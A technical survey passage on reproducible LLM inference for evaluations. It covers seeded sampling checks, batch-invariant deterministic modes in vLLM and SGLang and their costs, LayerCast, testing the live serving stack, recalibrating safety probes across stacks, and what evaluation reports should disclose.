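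Step 5 is necessary because the server can choose the wrong token even when the model computes the right probabilities. Anthropic's top-k fault affected token selection, so comparing the model's raw log-probabilities would probably have missed it.

### Checking tokens against a trusted copy

Random sampling makes step 5 harder, because two correct stacks can choose different tokens. A shared seed solves most of this problem. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which announced SGLang's deterministic mode, describes a sampler that adds noise to the logits and takes the highest total. In its usual form,

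$$y=\arg\max_v\left(\frac{z_v}{T}+g_v\right),$$

where $T$ is the temperature and the seed determines the noise $g_v$ (drawn from a Gumbel distribution). Anyone who knows the logits and the seed can calculate which token should have won.

*DiFR* (2025) checks a provider's outputs against a trusted reference copy of the model. The reference copy processes the provider's text and predicts each token using the same seed as the provider, and the method measures how far the provider's tokens diverge from those predictions. It detected sampling errors, simulated bugs and quantization. With 300 output tokens, it could distinguish a 4-bit copy from a correct one almost perfectly.

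A second version of the method compares compressed activations, and it detected 4-bit quantization about as well as the token version with only two output tokens. However, the provider has to compute and send the compressed activations, whereas the token version needs only the text and the seed. Neither version can show that the trusted copy is correct.

### Testing one server under different conditions

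An evaluator who controls only one stack can still check whether that stack's results depend on other requests. Xin and colleagues ran a test request in a reference batch, then repeated it in up to 26 test conditions. Two conditions repeated the same batch. The others changed the accompanying requests, the test request's position in the batch, or how much of its prompt came from the prefix cache. The researchers compared the exact bits of the first 16 log-probabilities, which reveals numerical changes that don't alter the text.

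With standard settings, SGLang failed 9 of the 26 conditions on Llama-3.1-70B and 5 on Qwen3-30B-A3B. vLLM, where some conditions didn't apply, failed 19 of 24 on Llama and 2 of 23 on Qwen. Someone who tried just a few conditions on the vLLM server running Qwen could have concluded that its results did not depend on the batch.

A similar check is useful before combining results from different machines. When *Same Request, Different Answer* moved part of its study to another rented GPU with a different driver version, it first reran two earlier passes of 80 episodes each there. Every token and reported log-probability matched.

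### Deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang

Both engines now offer a mode built on batch-invariant kernels, which keep each request's order of addition fixed. An evaluator can turn this mode on with one setting, though support varies by chip and feature.

| | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Many NVIDIA, AMD Instinct and Intel GPUs | NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Ascend chips, depending on the attention backend |
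| Prefix caching | Worked in *Exact on Paper*'s tests | Not supported with the FlashInfer attention backend |
| Several chips | Fixed order of addition, with an exception for some unusual data sizes | Batch-invariant on four GPUs in Xin and colleagues' tests |

vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the engine's documentation, still classifies the feature as beta. An earlier edition of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* required NVIDIA's H-series or B-series GPUs, so support has widened. The list of tested models now includes large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. The example for Huawei's Ascend chips in vLLM's *Batch Invariance* turns off both prefix caching and chunked prefill.

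SGLang's deterministic mode has also improved. At its launch in September 2025, it supported only dense models and was deterministic under tensor parallelism only with one or two GPUs. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* now includes an example with a mixture-of-experts model. The mode still doesn't support prefix caching with FlashInfer. This could affect evaluators using NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs, where the mode selects either FlashInfer or Triton by default. They can get both prefix caching and deterministic results by choosing Triton explicitly.

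Xin and colleagues also found that setting a seed does not always make SGLang's random sampling reproducible. Seeded responses were reproducible when every request in the batch used ordinary temperature sampling, but they changed in all 20 tests in which one other request used greedy decoding or a top-p cutoff. A server with many users will often mix these settings, so an evaluator who needs exact repeats should use the same sampling method for every request in the batch.

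### What does determinism cost?

LMSYS reported that SGLang's mode caused an average slowdown of 34% with its two fastest backends, in tests of an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU with prefix caching turned off. *Exact on Paper* reported that vLLM's mode was only about 4% slower on one consumer GPU, but that figure is rough because other jobs were sharing the GPU.

The slowdown was much greater when Xin and colleagues served larger models on four H100s. Depending on the workload, SGLang's mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per output token as its standard settings, and vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. The most extreme slowdowns came from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. The researchers were comparing these modes with their own system, so an independent measurement would be useful.

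The slowdown has several causes. *LLM-42* measured one batch-invariant kernel for matrix multiplication at 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for NVIDIA's standard library. It also found that a single request that required deterministic output could cut a server's throughput by 56%, because every request in the batch had to use the slower kernels.

An evaluator may accept such slowdowns more easily than a company serving the public. If an evaluation normally takes 10 hours, a threefold slowdown adds 20 hours once, while a company would need about three times as many chips for as long as it ran the service.

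Newer methods try to make determinism cheaper:

- *LLM-42* generates tokens with fast kernels, then checks them with a fixed order of addition and discards any that don't match. Only the requests that need determinism go through the check.
- *CoRun*'s padding lets a server keep the standard kernels for matrix multiplication and attention, whose batch-invariant versions cause most of the slowdown.
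- *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size and layout for the runs being compared and uses the framework's standard kernels.
- Detent keeps many fast kernels but stops the engine from choosing between them according to the batch.

Detent's approach works because many fast kernels are already batch-invariant once the engine fixes their parameters. Its software finds the few values through which the batch affects the choice of kernel and holds them constant. On the four-GPU servers, each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as with the standard settings. The best values depend on the traffic, however, and a server ran up to 4.2 times slower with values tuned for a different workload.

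### Two deterministic servers can still disagree

Determinism makes a stack's outputs repeatable, but two deterministic stacks can still give different answers. Xin and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B on the 1,319 GSM8K problems, once at a moderate load and once with all the problems submitted together. SGLang's deterministic mode scored 93.63% both times, and Detent scored 94.16% both times. Each method gave identical text at the two loads, so the differences between their answers are reproducible, although the accuracy gap of seven problems is small enough to be chance.

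A deterministic mode makes an evaluation repeatable but doesn't make it match the serving stack. To match exactly, both stacks need the same weights, settings, kernels, chips and order of addition. If the serving stack uses standard kernels, its answers will vary with its traffic, and no single run on the research stack can reproduce all of them.

### LayerCast

Computing in fp32 doesn't fix the order of addition, but it makes the resulting errors so small that they rarely change a token. Yuan and colleagues estimate that it doubles both memory use and inference time compared with bf16. Their alternative, LayerCast, saves some of the memory:

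1. It stores the weights of the model's linear layers in bf16.
2. When the model reaches a layer, it converts that layer's weights to fp32.
3. It does the multiplication in fp32, then repeats the process for the next layer.

LayerCast's conversion from bf16 to fp32 is exact, because fp32 can represent every bf16 value. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take about 14 GB in bf16 and 28 GB in fp32, but LayerCast holds only one layer's weights in fp32 at a time. Yuan and colleagues report that it uses 34% less memory overall than full fp32.

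With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of responses diverged across batch sizes and GPU configurations, compared with over 90% in bf16 for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on MATH500. LayerCast is therefore a good choice for a repeatable evaluation on modest hardware, though it doesn't guarantee identical results. It probably isn't much faster than fp32, since all the arithmetic still runs in fp32. Yuan and colleagues did not run large-scale tests on models above 70 billion parameters.

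If the serving stack computes in bf16, testing with LayerCast also leaves a difference between the test and serving stacks, because it removes noise that users will still encounter.

### The same result on one chip or eight

A small research machine and a large server can produce exactly the same results only if both use kernels whose output doesn't depend on the number of chips, such as the tree-based ones from Zhang and colleagues. They ran Qwen3-8B in vLLM on four GPUs and compared its token probabilities with those from a training engine that doesn't use tensor parallelism. Ordinary batch-invariant kernels reduced the gap slightly, while the tree-based kernels removed it. The researchers had to install the new kernels in both engines, so changing only the research stack wouldn't make the results match.

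On another four-GPU server, the full method increased response time by 22% to 63%. Batch invariance added 10% to 33%, and the tree-based operations another 5% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues describe their kernels as a demonstration and say engineers could still make them faster. They leave quantized formats to future work.

### Errors that repeat exactly

None of these methods undoes quantization. If 4-bit rounding changes a weight from 0.033 to 0.04, a deterministic kernel uses 0.04 every time. LayerCast would convert 0.04 to fp32 and still multiply by 0.04. vLLM's list of tested models includes several quantized ones. Its mode makes their answers repeatable but doesn't restore the original models' answers.

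Quantization with a batch-wide scale also undermines determinism, so Xin and colleagues note that batch-invariant fp8 serving needs per-token or fixed scales.

A deterministic mode can also reproduce a bug exactly. If a server adds the wrong marker to every prompt, the model will give the same wrong answer on every run, and the evaluator may mistake this consistency for reliability. The mode could even hide a bug by avoiding the kernel or batch size that triggers it. To find such errors, evaluators need to compare results with those of an independent implementation or run a task whose correct result they already know.

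Determinism makes deliberate changes easier to study. *Exact on Paper* recommends using batch-invariant kernels to test a new serving feature, because one run before the change and one after are then enough to attribute every flip to the feature.

### Testing on the serving stack itself

The most direct way to learn how a served model behaves is to test the service. The test then covers the quantization, chat template, kernels, filters and routing that users encounter, even if the evaluator doesn't know about them. Because it covers everything at once, the evaluator can't tell from a failure alone what caused it.

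*Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (Gretz, Halfon and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at IBM and Red Hat test a new inference stack before each release. They first send short scripted requests through the stack, then run real agents and record every model call. They replay the recordings at increasing loads to decide how much hardware they need. Finally, they run agents on the exact software images they plan to deploy and compare the success rate with the previous version's.

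Replaying recorded sessions is more repeatable than rerunning live agents, which may take a different path each time. At the 95th percentile, a replayed session used at most 1.18 times as many input tokens as the original, while live reruns used up to 4.98 times as many. Evaluators still need live tests, though, because a replay doesn't measure whether an agent completes its task.

Gretz and colleagues also tracked which parts of vLLM's Python code ran under live, replayed and synthetic traffic. Each type ran some code that the others didn't, so short, separate safety prompts would probably leave some of that code untested. Their pipeline doesn't cover safety evaluation, but a developer could add safety prompts to its release tests.

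Outside evaluators using a public API can read the responses but usually can't see the activations, choose the server or control which other requests it processes at the same time. Special access to a test server solves some of these problems, but only if the developer configures that server the same way as the public ones.

Privacy limits the use of real traffic. Gretz and colleagues note that recording full production requests generally requires users' explicit consent, and leave this to future work. An evaluator can avoid needing consent by sending test prompts through the live service, as Anthropic said it would do with its continuous quality evaluations, but those prompts may not resemble what users ask.

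Results from a live service are also harder to repeat because they can depend on what earlier requests left in the cache. Clearing the cache can fail too. *Same Request, Different Answer* checked how many cached tokens the server was using and confirmed that one engine's command for clearing the cache had reported success but left it intact.

An evaluator can't keep a live service from changing, so it is better to sample it widely. If 5% of new conversations go to a faulty server, 59 separate conversations give a 95% chance of reaching a faulty server at least once. At 0.8%, the initial rate of Anthropic's routing bug, the same chance takes about 370 conversations. The conversations should be new and spread over different times and preferably different accounts, because later messages may return to the same server.

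Evaluators can save compute by running the full evaluation on the research stack and only a random subset of it on both stacks. With 1,000 shared prompts and a typical flip rate, a consistent shift of 2 points would stand out from random flips, but a small shift in a very rare behaviour would not.

### Refitting probes and sparse autoencoders

An operator can recalibrate a probe for the serving stack it will run on. The easiest way is to run labelled examples through that stack, collect the probe's scores and choose a new threshold. This corrects a uniform shift in the scores. If quantization lowers every score by 0.3, lowering the threshold by 0.3 restores the original classifications.

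Setting a threshold that rarely causes false alarms takes many harmless examples. If an operator allows one false alarm per 1,000 harmless requests, a test set of 10,000 such requests should produce about 10 false alarms, with a typical random error of about 3. A set of 1,000 would produce one on average, which is too few to estimate the rate well.

If the probe ranks examples less accurately on the new serving stack, the operator can retrain it on activations from that stack, or on a mixture from every chip type and number format in use. Changing the threshold alone won't fix the ranking. A probe that monitors replies also needs new labels wherever the stack has changed the text.

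Sparse autoencoders need more work because they contain thousands of features. Running the same text through both stacks would show which features have changed scale and which now respond to different tokens. A feature that has only changed scale may just need a new threshold. If many features respond to different tokens, researchers could continue training the autoencoder on the serving stack's activations, but would then have to recheck the feature labels.

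Khatri's results suggest that a change in batch size rarely justifies recalibrating when the text is the same. Quantization is a stronger reason to recalibrate.

### What should an evaluation report state?

Some published work already describes its stack well. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 names the model's number format and the GPU types, and explains how CAISI checked its setup against the developer's published scores. *Same Request, Different Answer* provides its engine versions, launch settings and model checksums (short codes that identify the exact files).

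A report that readers can compare with a deployed model should state:

- the exact model version, and the number formats of its weights, activations and KV cache
- the engine and its version, the attention backend, and whether a deterministic mode was on
- the type and number of chips, and how the model was divided among them
- the chat template, sampling settings and token limit, including any defaults the engine applied
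- the batch sizes, and whether the engine used prefix caching or speculative decoding
- for a hosted model, the provider, the dates of the requests, and any known filters or rerouting
- the number of repeated runs and the noise floor
- the result of any comparison with the serving stack, with flips in each direction counted separately

For evaluations with random sampling, Yuan and colleagues also recommend reporting the mean accuracy over several runs, the average response length and error bars. For a single greedy run, they recommend using fp32. Interpretability studies should also report which stack produced the activations and where in the model the researchers copied them.

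If an outside evaluator cannot learn all of this from a provider, the report should name the missing details. The request dates are then especially important because they let readers check the results against any serving fault the provider discloses later.
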